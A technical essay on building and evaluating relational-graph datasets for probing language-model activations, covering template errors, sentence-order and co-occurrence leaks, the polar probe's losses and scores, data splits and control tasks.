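1. **Read every template once.** Fill it with two names and ask someone who doesn't know the intended relation to write down what the sentence states. A random sample is a poor substitute. Fifty one-link StepGame stories would contain at least one wrong sentence 98% of the time, but any particular template would appear among them only about 21% of the time.

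2. **Parse each text back into a graph.** The parser must not use the generator's own list of templates. If it looks up "B is placed at the bottom of A" in the faulty list, it gets back the intended relation, A below B, and the error passes the check. A second person can write the parser, or a language model can do the parsing. Language models make mistakes of their own, so a person should settle any disagreement. GPT-3, for example, took a position between 2 and 3 on a clock face to mean "right" instead of "upper right".

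3. **Solve the parsed graph for every possible answer.** A program that stops at the first answer will miss stories like the one about Orville. Its rules should come from the meanings of the words, including the fact that everyone has two grandfathers, and not from the rules that produced the labels.

4. **Compare the result with the source graph.** The comparison has to allow for inverse wordings. *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022) reproduces a CLUTRR record in which the story calls Michael Dorothy's brother, while the stored link makes Dorothy Michael's sister. Converting one into the other requires Dorothy's gender, which the record stores separately. Keeping the graph, the genders and the text together makes this step possible.

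5. **Read a sample of finished texts by hand.** This is how a designer notices a grandfather called Elizabeth. If 100 randomly chosen texts contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, since at that rate a clean sample of 100 would turn up only about one time in twenty.

A probing dataset needs a stricter comparison than a set of questions does, because the probe's targets include every pair of entities. A reversed template is especially misleading because it leaves all the path distances unchanged. The existence score therefore still has the right target, but the text contradicts the direction of the link in the answer key. The results would then look like those of a model that represents which entities are linked but often reverses left and right.

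## Shuffling the sentences, and what shuffling does not hide

The order of a text's sentences can reveal its graph. Suppose a generator describes a chain of letters from greatest to least: "*x* is greater than *z*. *z* is greater than *y*. *y* is greater than *c*." The text mentions *x* first, *z* second, *y* third and *c* fourth. The gap between two letters in this order always equals the number of links between them, so a probe that reads only each letter's place in that order gets a perfect existence score.

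The five-object layout has the same weakness, because its links form a single path from the shirt to the key. If the text follows that path, the order of mention again matches every path distance and scores 1, while a perfect map of the scene scores only 0.93. The probe would therefore score higher by recovering the order of mention than by recovering the layout.

Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore state the links in random order and choose at random between the two wordings of each link. A graph with $m$ links then has

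$$m! \times 2^m$$

descriptions, because the sentences can come in $m!$ orders and each has two versions. The five-object layout has four links and $24 \times 16 = 384$ descriptions, and a chain of ten letters has more than 185 million. Each test graph appears in 30 of its descriptions.

Shuffling weakens the leak but doesn't remove it, because when a sentence introduces two new objects, they are both linked and next to each other in the order of mention. A prediction from the order of first mention still has an average existence score of 0.32 over all 384 descriptions of the five-object layout. The score varies widely between descriptions. For example, stating the links in the order ball–plane, plane–clock, ball–shirt, clock–key gives 0.01. A designer can calculate the score for each description and discard those where it is high.

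### The list of names at the end

Diego-Simón and colleagues noticed a version of this problem. Their texts never describe the absence of a relation, so related entities tend to be close together in the text. If they applied the probe to the names in the description, it could use the distance between words as a proxy for graph distance. They therefore apply it to the names in the closing question, which lists them in a fixed order.

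The list comes after the whole description and contains each name only once. An entity with several links occurs several times in the description, so the researcher would have to choose which of its vectors to use there.

The fixed order must be unrelated to the graph. This is easy on the grid, where the generator assigns names to cells at random. If a family generator created the grandparents first and then listed people in the order it created them, the list would reveal the generations. Alphabetical order avoids this. Diego-Simón and colleagues' printed example, "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", follows the order of their pool of names, which puts the men first. If all their lists follow that order, a name's position also reveals the person's gender, although the name already does that.

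The list determines where the probe reads, but not what information the vectors contain. When a layer computes the vector for *ball* in the list, it can use the earlier occurrences of *ball*, which may carry information about their place in the text.

### Models keep track of the order of mention

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) found that models use the order of mention to locate facts. The texts were lists such as "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about one of the people. Zhou recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and measured how it changed when the question switched to another person.

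The hypothesis is that this activation has the form

$$h = c + a_p + \varepsilon,$$

where $c$ depends on the text, $p$ is the place of the relevant fact in the list, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. The vector $a_p$, which Zhou calls a fact address, is the same for every text. Switching the question from the first fact to the second should then always add $a_2 - a_1$, whoever the people are and whatever they eat. Zhou estimated this difference by averaging the change over many texts, and called the result an ordinal vector.

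The first test ran Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on lists of two facts. With new names, the change pointed in nearly the same direction as the average, with cosines of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92. Swapping the two facts while keeping the questions the same reversed the direction, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. If the activation had represented the person named in the question, swapping the facts would have made no difference.

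Zhou then tested whether the models use these addresses. Suppose a model is given four facts and a question about Petra, whose fact comes first. If it uses the addresses, adding the ordinal vector from the first place to the second should make it give the food of Freya, whose fact comes second. Zhou added the vector once, at a single layer, and counted an answer only if it named the right food in full.

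| Change to the activation | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector computed on other texts | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |
| The model's own activation for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The last row is the ceiling, because it uses the activation the model would have had if the question had been about Freya. In another test, Zhou replaced the whole activation with one from a different text, with a question about a different fact. The models then gave the food at that fact's place in the list, but from their own text, in 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% of cases. The transferred activation evidently contained a place in the list and not yet the food itself.

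In these lists, the second fact also contains the second name and is a certain number of tokens from the question, so a model could be using any of these to find the answer. Zhou separated them with texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", where Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. A vector chosen by the order of facts redirected the answer in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama, while one chosen by the order of names never did. When filler text changed the distances in tokens, the models followed the order of facts much more often than the distance. Vectors computed from a list of the names, without the facts, redirected the answer in at most 3.9% of cases.

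The effect was weaker in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, where the vector succeeded in 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0% of cases. It also weakened in longer lists. With eight facts, the rates were 33.7%, 21.1% and 7.2%, and the first fact was the easiest to reach. The addresses of later facts were closer together, which would make them easier to confuse. A dataset that always stated horizontal links first could therefore make them look easier to represent than other relation types. Shuffling spreads the advantage of coming first evenly across types.

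The same pattern appeared in other models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But the addresses accounted for only 66%, 29% and 49% of the variation in activations between questions about the same text in the three main models. The vector worked least well in Llama-3.1-8B, which Diego-Simón and colleagues used for most of their experiments.

One of Zhou's experiments comes closer to a relational graph. It used lists such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David. Emma loves Frank", with questions like "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?". The activation depended on both the fact's place in the list and the role in question, lover or loved. Together they accounted for 82%, 65% and 70% of the variation, and the identity of the person named in the question accounted for none.

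The experiments don't show directly that the polar probe reads order of mention. Zhou measured the activation after a question about a single fact, while the polar probe reads the vectors of names in a list. Each person in the "loves" experiment also took part in only one fact, whereas the ball in the five-object layout takes part in two. However, Zhou cites earlier studies that found similar indices, assigned in order of introduction, on the entities themselves, so the names in the list may carry them too.

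*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) found no sign that better models discard the order of the rules they are given. Tao gave shuffled lists of rules, such as $F(3) = 7$ and $G(7) = -2$, to 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and asked for the result of applying several rules in turn. Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orders. Tao averaged the activations over the whole prompt and measured how far apart the averages for different orders were, relative to the variation between problems in the same order.

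Models that solved more of the shuffled problems also separated the orders more clearly in their activations, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.73 on two-step problems and 0.62 on three-step problems. After allowing for model size, the three-step correlation was no longer statistically significant. Averaging activations over the whole prompt may also pick up superficial traces of position, so the result doesn't show that representing the order helps a model reason. However, a model can answer correctly in every order even when its activations differ between orders.

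Order therefore remains in the activations as noise for a probe. If order only adds a vector, as in Zhou's equation, averaging each name's vector over many shuffled descriptions of the same graph should cancel most of this noise. But averaging does not remove anything that is the same in every description, including which entities share a sentence.

### Linked entities share a sentence

In all 384 descriptions of the five-object layout, the ball and the plane share a sentence, while the shirt and the key do not. Shuffling reorders the sentences and flipping swaps the names within them, but neither changes which names appear together. Since the descriptions contain every link and nothing else, two objects are linked exactly when their names share a sentence. A program can therefore recover every link by counting shared sentences, without using the relation words.

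Shuffling also doesn't hide how often each entity is mentioned. Each link includes both of its entities once, so an entity appears in the description once for each of its links. In a chain of letters, the greatest and the least appear once and all the others twice, which reveals which letters are at the ends.

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) acknowledge a shortcut of this kind in their own test. They describe a line of people in shuffled sentences and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. If Amy appears in only one sentence, and it puts her in front of Bob, she must be at the front of the line. A model can answer from that sentence alone, however long the line is.

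The size of these leaks is easy to calculate for the five-object layout. The second row below predicts that objects with fewer mentions are further from everything else. The third predicts one distance for pairs that share a sentence and a larger one for all other pairs.

| What the prediction uses | Existence score |
|---|---|
| Order of first mention, averaged over all descriptions | 0.32 |
| Number of mentions | 0.59 |
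| Whether two names share a sentence | 0.89 |
| Position on a perfect map | 0.93 |

Counting shared sentences scores almost as high as a perfect map, and higher than the scores of around 0.80 that Diego-Simón and colleagues report at the best layers. Their scores are averages over many graphs, so the comparison is rough. But a model can score 0.80 without having worked out a layout.

Counting shared sentences could also explain why scores are lower on larger graphs. On chains of letters, a perfect representation scores 1 at any length, but the shared-sentence prediction falls from 0.89 with five letters to 0.70 with ten. The prediction separates neighbouring letters from other pairs but can't rank those other pairs, whose number grows with the chain.

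A linear probe can read this kind of information from distances. Suppose each name has its own perpendicular vector of length 1, and the model adds to it the vectors of all the names that share a sentence with it. The results are

- shirt: *shirt* + *ball*
- ball: *shirt* + *ball* + *plane*
- plane: *ball* + *plane* + *clock*
- clock: *plane* + *clock* + *key*
- key: *clock* + *key*

The shirt and the ball differ only by *plane*, so the squared distance between them is 1. The shirt and the clock have nothing in common, so the squared distance between them is 5. Distances between these blended vectors have an existence score of 0.90, although the vectors contain no information about left, right, above or below.

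Real models do seem to build something like this. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced random walks over words in ring, grid and hexagonal arrangements, and the words' activations took on the shape of the graph. The walks contain no relation words, so the results show that adjacency in the text can be enough to produce a grid in the activations. Lepori and colleagues describe the core idea as pushing adjacent words to be similar. The effect may be weaker in descriptions, which state each link only once, than in walks, which repeat it many times.

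The type score is much better protected. The fact that the ball and the plane appear in the same sentence doesn't show whether the ball is left or right of the plane. A program that also checks which relation word the sentence contains, but ignores word order, can infer that the two are side by side. It can't infer which is on the left, because the generator chooses between "left of" and "right of" at random.

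Family trees are an exception. A reader who sees *Amelia*, *James* and *mother* in a shuffled sentence can still tell that Amelia is the mother, because James is a man's name. Gender doesn't identify the mother when the other person is her daughter, so comparing type scores for same-gender and different-gender parent-child pairs would show whether the probe relies on this cue.

### What the published controls rule out

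Diego-Simón and colleagues ran several controls, but none removes the co-occurrence leak from the existence score:

- **Random weights.** The near-chance scores on an untrained model rule out the possibility that the probe finds the graph by itself. But connecting a name in the list to its earlier occurrences is something a model has to learn, so an untrained model would also fail to gather the names that share its sentences.
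- **No trained projection.** Existence scores were close to chance when they measured distances in the full activation space. This shows that co-occurrence doesn't dominate the whole vector, but the trained projection could still pick it out.
- **A "linear baseline".** This also scored close to chance. In work on syntax, the name usually refers to a guess based on word order alone. If it means the same here, it tests for position and not for shared sentences.
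- **New relation words.** Replacing "below" with "underneath" leaves the shared sentences unchanged, so a probe that relied on them would pass this test.
- **New names.** These lowered scores considerably, which could happen to a probe that had learned to read blends of particular names, but also to one that had learned a map for them.

The objection also fits the finding that the probe's mistakes about which entities were linked did not correlate with worse answers from the model. We would expect this if the existence score measured co-occurrence, which doesn't help much in answering "Which variable is immediately greater than *y*?". This isn't proof, since a correlation can be absent for many reasons.

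The existence scores don't necessarily come from co-occurrence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found both copying and inference of the graph in random walks, and the same could be true of descriptions, but the dataset's design can't separate the two.

### Stronger controls

The simplest addition is a counting baseline. For each test text, a script can give every name a vector that records how often that name shares a sentence with each other name. Training the polar probe on these vectors, with the same graphs and scores, shows how much of the result counting could produce. Only the difference between this baseline and the score on the model's activations would be evidence that the activations contain more than these counts.

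A second control adds a sentence for each pair of unlinked entities, such as "The shirt is the same colour as the key". The five-object layout has six such pairs, which brings the total to ten sentences. Every pair then occurs together once, and every object occurs four times. Neither count carries any information about the graph, so the model has to keep track of what each sentence states about the pair.

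The extra sentences could instead deny a link, as in "The shirt is not next to the key", but this risks adding a new difficulty. When Jiang and Zhai reworded a description by reversing its relations, Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer to both versions in 75.2% of cases. When they used negations instead, it did so in 60.2%. Neutral sentences are probably safer, but large graphs also need many of them. A chain of ten letters would need 36.

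Leaving out a link that the reader can infer gives the clearest test, because counting and a map then make opposite predictions. Take four objects on a square:

```
shirt    key
ball    plane
```

The text states that the ball is left of the plane, the shirt is above the ball and the key is above the plane. The shirt and the key are neighbours on the map, but the text omits the link between them, so they never share a sentence and are three stated links apart, further than any other pair. If the probe places them as close together as the ball and the plane, the model must have combined all three sentences. Family trees allow a similar test by omitting "Anna is the sister of Ben", which follows from their shared parents.

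*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind with random walks. The researchers withheld certain transitions from the walk and inserted them in the test sequences. The model still predicted these unseen steps and clearly separated neighbours from non-neighbours, so it had learned more than a list of the pairs it had read. However, that walk was 2,048 tokens long, and four sentences about a layout give a model much less to learn from.

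An easier option is to keep the dataset as it is and score only the pairs that never share a sentence. This works poorly on small layouts. For the six unlinked pairs of the five-object layout, the distances have the same order in the blended vectors as in a perfect map, so no rank correlation can distinguish the two. Longer chains work better. Among the eight inner letters of a ten-letter chain, the distance between blended vectors is the same for every pair at least three links apart. If the probe's predicted distances keep growing from three links to seven, the activations contain more than blends of immediate neighbours.

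Scrambling the words within each sentence would complement these tests. *The ball is left of the plane* might become *plane left the is ball of the*, which keeps both objects in the same sentence but no longer identifies which one is on the left. The type score should fall. If the existence score barely changes, the model may only need the objects to appear in the same sentence.

Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, gave models science questions that required combining two facts, and shuffled the words of each fact. Accuracy hardly changed. When asked only to restore the original word order, LLaMA 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%, so the models probably had not been reconstructing the sentences internally to answer the questions. Removing the answer's keywords from the facts lowered accuracy much more, by 14 to 34 points. Those models are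 old, but the method would work equally well on current ones.

### What shuffling costs

A story is also easier to follow when its sentences run along the chain, because each one extends what came before. After shuffling, a reader may have to remember several separate pieces until a later sentence joins them. A low probe score on shuffled text may therefore reflect the difficulty of assembling the graph rather than an inability to represent it.

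Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, measured this effect on the models of the time. They generated logic problems with rules such as "If fum, then wozz" and asked for a step-by-step proof, which counted only if every step was valid. Each problem appeared with its rules in several orders. They described these with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rules follow the order of the proof, −1 when they run backwards, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. With 12 rules, the accuracies were:

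| Model | τ = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

All the models did best with the rules in proof order, but they differed on other orders. GPT-4-turbo coped fairly well with the exact reverse, perhaps because it could work backwards from the conclusion, while PaLM 2-L did worst with that order. Models often tried to use the rules in the order they appeared, and if the next rule didn't apply yet, they invented a fact to make it apply. Adding irrelevant rules made the effect of order larger, which is a reason for caution about the neutral sentences suggested above.

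In *ReCogLab*, Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) present a Google DeepMind generator that produces relational problems from a configuration file, which sets the number of entities, the order of the sentences and the amount of extra text. For chains of comparisons, they generated the same kind of problem in sorted, reversed and random order. Nearly all the models did worse with random order than with sorted order, and even reversed order helped compared with random order. In both ordered versions, neighbouring sentences always share an entity.

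Liu and colleagues also found that lengthening a text by adding entities to the graph lowered accuracy much more steeply than lengthening it with irrelevant sentences about the existing entities. This supports using neutral sentences as a control, provided that the researcher first measures how much those sentences lower the scores by themselves.

The accuracy a model loses when premises are shuffled depends partly on how it was trained. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, fine-tuned models on logic problems, with and without extra copies that had shuffled premises. On one benchmark, adding these copies raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 70.7% to 81.7% on ordered problems and from 68.7% to 80.2% on shuffled ones. Models trained with the copies also did better after equal numbers of training steps, so longer training doesn't fully explain the gain. The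 Llama models still generally did 2 to 3% better on ordered problems.

More recent results suggest that rewording now lowers accuracy more than shuffling does. Jiang and Zhai described lines of 4 to 1,024 people to six GPT and Qwen models. Giving a GPT model the same text in a second random order changed its accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Replacing every "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy" lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 by a further 9.1 points and that of GPT-5 by 11.2. However, both orders in the first comparison were random, so it doesn't show how much easier a sorted text would be.

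Average accuracy did not show the full damage. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 73% of questions correctly on average over the two versions, but it got both versions of the same problem right only 57% of the time. It did much better on short lines, averaging 98% with four people, the size of many scenes in a probing dataset.

Letting a model reason before it answered nearly eliminated the difficulty. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original texts and 82.6% on the reworded ones, averaged over all lengths up to 1,024. With high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% and 99.4%. A probe can't benefit from this reasoning, because it is applied to the activations at the end of the description, before the model has written anything. Scores on shuffled descriptions therefore measure what a model works out while reading, and could underestimate what it can work out with more time.

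A probing study could borrow ReCogLab's approach to estimate how much difficulty shuffling adds. The researcher would train the probe only on shuffled descriptions, so that it has little reason to rely on position, and then test it on each graph in shuffled, sorted and reversed order. Higher scores on both ordered versions would suggest that shuffling had made the graph harder to assemble. To check that the probe isn't relying on position, the researcher could also test it on descriptions whose order follows the path of a different graph with the same entities. A probe that relies on position would tend to recover the wrong graph.

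## Decoding the graph from activations

The polar probe takes one activation for each name in the closing question and turns these activations into distances and directions. It is based on the structural probe, a method for recovering grammar that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019.

### From distances to directions

Hewitt's account of the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, begins with parse trees, which link each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", *chef* is one link from *was* and *store* is four. The distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, because words at distance 1 are directly linked.

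An activation contains much besides grammar, so Hewitt and Manning trained a matrix $B$ to project activations $h_i$ and $h_j$ into a smaller space where

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j.$$

They used the squared distance because it worked considerably better in practice. It can also match any tree exactly if each link has its own perpendicular axis, as in the metro example. But distances have no direction, so "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same distances between their words.

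Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added the direction. They trained $B$ so that the differences $B(h_i - h_j)$ point the same way for links of the same type and are at right angles for links of different types. They measured how often two links of the same type were better aligned than two of different types; chance is 50%. The polar probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74%, and a polar probe on an untrained model 50%. Raw activations without a probe reached 80%, probably because nouns already cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs. Words alone can thus reveal part of a link's type, as first names do in the family trees.

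For relational graphs, Diego-Simón and colleagues replaced words with entities. The probe calculates

$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j)$$

for every pair. The length of $\delta_{ij}$ is the predicted distance, and its cosine with a learned vector $p_r$, the prototype of relation type $r$, shows how well the pair fits that type. A cosine of 1 means that the link runs from $i$ to $j$, and −1 means that it runs from $j$ to $i$.

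Suppose $B$ sends the activations for the five-object layout to exactly the objects' positions on the grid. The prototype for "left of" is then $(-1, 0)$ and the one for "below" is $(0, -1)$. These are some of the results:

| Difference | Vector | Length | Cosine with "left of" | Cosine with "below" | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball − plane | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| plane − ball | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | yes |
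| clock − key | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| ball − clock | (−2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| plane − key | (−1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | no |

### Two losses and two scores

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The structural loss is 1 minus the existence score, averaged over graphs. Ranks change in jumps, which training by small adjustments can't follow, so Diego-Simón and colleagues use a smoothed version of ranking. The angular loss covers only linked pairs. For each link and each relation type, it takes the squared difference between the cosine and the answer key, and averages the results. The total is

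$$L = L_{\text{structural}} + 5\,L_{\text{angular}}.$$

They chose the weight of 5 by trying several values. Its effect is visible in the conflict described earlier, where straightening the path from the shirt to the key gives a perfect existence score but confuses the relation types. Ignoring the smoothing, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Structural loss | Angular loss | Total |
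|---|---|---|---|
| Grid map | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0.375 | 1.88 |

On the straight line, ball − shirt and clock − key point in opposite directions even though both links are "below", so no single prototype can fit both. The angular loss therefore pushes the probe strongly towards the map.

The type score is the rank correlation between the cosines and the answer key, and by its definition it includes the unlinked pairs that the angular loss leaves out. This lowers the score of a perfect map. The ball and the clock have no link, so the key records 0, but the clock is directly to the right of the ball and the cosine is 1. The layout has 20 ordered pairs and two relation types, which makes 40 cosines to rank. In the answer key, four entries are 1, four are −1 and 32 are 0. With tied ranks averaged as before, the correlation is

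$$\rho = \frac{2448}{\sqrt{5140 \times 2592}} \approx 0.67.$$

When an ordering of $n$ letters forms a perfect line, every cosine is 1 or −1, however far apart the letters are, and the type score is $\sqrt{2/n}$. The score is therefore 0.63 for five letters and 0.45 for ten.

Diego-Simón and colleagues report type scores that peak between about 0.50 and 0.70. These may be close to what a perfect map would achieve, even though they are lower than the existence scores of 0.80. A designer could raise a perfect map's score to 1 by scoring only the linked pairs.

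### Six hundred texts, thirty graphs

For each domain, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a separate probe on every layer, using 30 graphs with 20 descriptions each. They used another 50 graphs with 20 descriptions each for validation, and 50 more with 30 descriptions each for testing. The projected vectors normally had 512 numbers, a width known as the probe's rank. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so $B$ has $512 \times 4{,}096$, or about 2.1 million, weights.

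The training set is small by comparison. With five entities per graph, the 600 texts supply 3,000 activations, but only 300 true distances and about 120 links. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix of this size can map each one to any chosen point. The probe could then fit even random labels, so only scores on unseen graphs, not on the training texts, are evidence that the activations encode the graph.

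The 600 texts are also far from 600 independent samples, because all 20 descriptions of a graph have the same answer. They show the probe how activations vary with wording and order, but not how they vary with the graph. The same applies to the 1,500 test texts. If the scores of two descriptions of one graph have a correlation of $r$, then $N$ texts with $m$ descriptions per graph are worth about

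$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.5$, the 1,500 test texts are worth about 97, and an error bar that treated them all as independent would be only a quarter of the correct width. The simplest remedy is to average the 30 scores for each graph and calculate the error from the 50 averages.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, had a similar problem with 1,000 sets of three related sentences, and grouped their errors by set instead of treating the 3,000 sentences as independent. They also caution against reporting only the layer with the strongest effect. Two effects measured on the same pair of words did not peak at the same layer in any of their 13 models, so they reported the share of layers at which each effect held. A researcher who wants a single layer should choose it on the validation graphs and score it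 on the test graphs.

### Splitting by graph

Splitting the texts at random would put descriptions of the same graph in both the training and test sets. The probe could then recognise the graph from its list of names and reproduce the distances it had learned. All descriptions of a graph must therefore be in the same set.

This problem has also come up in other probing studies, such as *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which used questions about scientists to train a probe for false answers. Some scientists appeared in several questions, so splitting by question put the same people in both the training and test sets. The main results use a split by person instead.

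A leaky split can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. Splitting the pairs between the training and test sets meant that the probe trained on a near-copy of each test item with the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, but rose to 56% when both members of a pair stayed in the same set. Anyone who had used the first figure to choose a layer would have been misled. The same study describes a simpler fault, in which the software added the beginning-of-sequence token twice. A probe on one Mistral model scored at chance until the researchers removed the duplicate.

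Splitting the data by graph doesn't guarantee that the test graphs have new shapes. Every ordering of five letters is a chain of five, so a held-out ordering differs from the training ones only in which letter goes where. The split still prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising, but it doesn't test whether the probe would work on a graph with a different shape.

Layouts vary more, but five connected cells can form only 63 shapes, counting rotations and reflections separately. If the sampler produced them all equally often, about 38% of test layouts would repeat the shape of one of the 30 training layouts. A stricter split would keep test shapes out of the training set, for instance by training on layouts without loops and testing on those that contain a square.

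### Control tasks

A probe with two million weights may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict those labels, which a probe can do only by memorising the label for each word. They call the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random labels the probe's selectivity.

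| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes were equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with a large hidden layer was almost as accurate on random labels, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Limiting the rank reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. The first layer of ELMo had slightly higher accuracy than the second, but the second had 5.4 points higher selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on random labels), perhaps because the first makes it easier to identify the word itself.

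*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike language. A word like *love* can be a noun or a verb, but its random label in a control task never changes, so the ideal solution is a lookup table.

A control task applied directly to relational graphs would give each of the 13 names a fixed random cell and derive the answer key from those cells. A polar probe would probably do very well on this task, because it would only have to recognise 13 names. Its selectivity would then be close to zero, but this wouldn't undermine its scores on the real task, because the dataset gives the names new positions in every graph and a lookup table from names to fixed cells wouldn't help there.

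A more useful control would shuffle the names in each graph's answer key once and use that shuffled key for every description of the graph. The training score would then show how much the probe can memorise, and the score on unseen graphs should be close to zero.

Researchers can also avoid training a probe. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) warn that fitted projections can find structure that isn't there, and use a comparison with no learned parameters. They compared the differences between words for states of water, such as from *icy water* to *boiling water*, with the corresponding differences in Celsius temperature. Similarities among the word differences had a rank correlation of 0.62 with similarities among the temperature differences. With randomly shuffled labels, the correlation still averaged 0.31, because two differences that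 share an endpoint are similar whatever the labels. Researchers should therefore measure the chance level for a score based on pairs instead of assuming it is zero.

Decoding relational graphs seems to require a trained projection, since the existence scores were near chance without one. But the type scores for layouts and family trees were still high when only the prototypes were trained, so the projection doesn't create the directions in those two domains.

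### Scores and what they rule out

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, both scores peaked around layers 12 to 15, at about 0.80 for existence and 0.50 to 0.70 for type. They stayed near zero at every layer of a copy with random weights, so the network's size alone does not explain the result.

The scores fell somewhat after the middle layers but remained high, unlike scores for syntax, which collapse in those later layers. Results for the last layers vary across other studies. An and colleagues found that their probes' results dropped sharply in the final layers, and concluded that the model doesn't preserve the layout while producing its answer. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) reports only a mild decline in Qwen3-14B for a different kind of graph, one of how the steps of an argument depend on one another.

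To see how the code develops, Diego-Simón and colleagues probed nine published copies of the open model OLMo-7B from different stages of training. Both scores rose gradually and were still rising at the last copy. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, scores rose with size in all five domains. Larger models have longer activations, which could help any probe, but this alone can't explain the rise, because the probe's rank was the same throughout and untrained models scored near chance at every size.

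Neither trend shows what the models have learned. A better-trained or larger model may be better at constructing a map, but it may also be better at connecting a name in the list to the sentences that mention it, which would raise an existence score based on shared sentences.

Adding two entities to the graphs more than halved the type scores for thematic roles and metro maps, but the scoring explains only part of this drop. A perfect map of the five-object layout would have a type score of 0.67, compared with 0.86 if the clock and the key were removed, so going from three objects to five would lower a perfect map's score by about a fifth. Most of the drop must therefore come from the model, the probe or the small training set. Training on more graphs would help to separate these causes, because it would mainly benefit a probe that lacked data.

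Three of the changes affected only the texts: removing the introductory prompt, using new relation words and using new names. Only the new names lowered the scores a lot, and all the scores stayed well above the untrained baseline, so the probe has not just memorised entries for particular pairs, such as the plane and the ball. The drop with new names suggests that the probe relies partly on features of the 13 names it was trained on, which isn't surprising with so many weights and so few names. Drawing the training names from a pool of several hundred would show how much of the drop is due to the probe.

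### Rank and shared subspaces

Diego-Simón and colleagues varied the probe's rank from 2 to 1,024 and found that about 32 dimensions were enough to achieve most of the performance. The code therefore occupies a small part of the activation space, and a probe for Llama could use about 131,000 weights instead of 2.1 million.

However, a perfect layout needs only two dimensions. The blends of names from the previous section, which show only who shares a sentence with whom, need about one dimension for each of the 13 names. A rank-32 probe can capture either, so saturation at rank 32 doesn't distinguish them. A rank-2 probe would be a stricter test, because projecting 13 unrelated name vectors onto a plane loses much of the information about who shares a sentence. For orderings, the type score peaked with two dimensions, which fits a code that arranges the letters along a line.

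Diego-Simón and colleagues also asked whether the model represents different domains along the same directions. They mapped each domain's prototypes back into the activation space and measured how much the resulting subspaces overlapped, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Most pairs of domains barely overlapped, with the clear exception of layouts and orderings. The subspaces were also largely separate from the model's initial word vectors, so the probe isn't simply reading the names' initial vectors.

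The overlap between layouts and orderings is more informative than the separations, because random subspaces are nearly perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The expected overlap between a random direction and the plane spanned by two others is only about 0.0005. Layouts and orderings both involve comparing positions along an axis, which would explain a shared code. Their prompts also both ask for positions, but so does the prompt for metro maps, which overlapped less with both.

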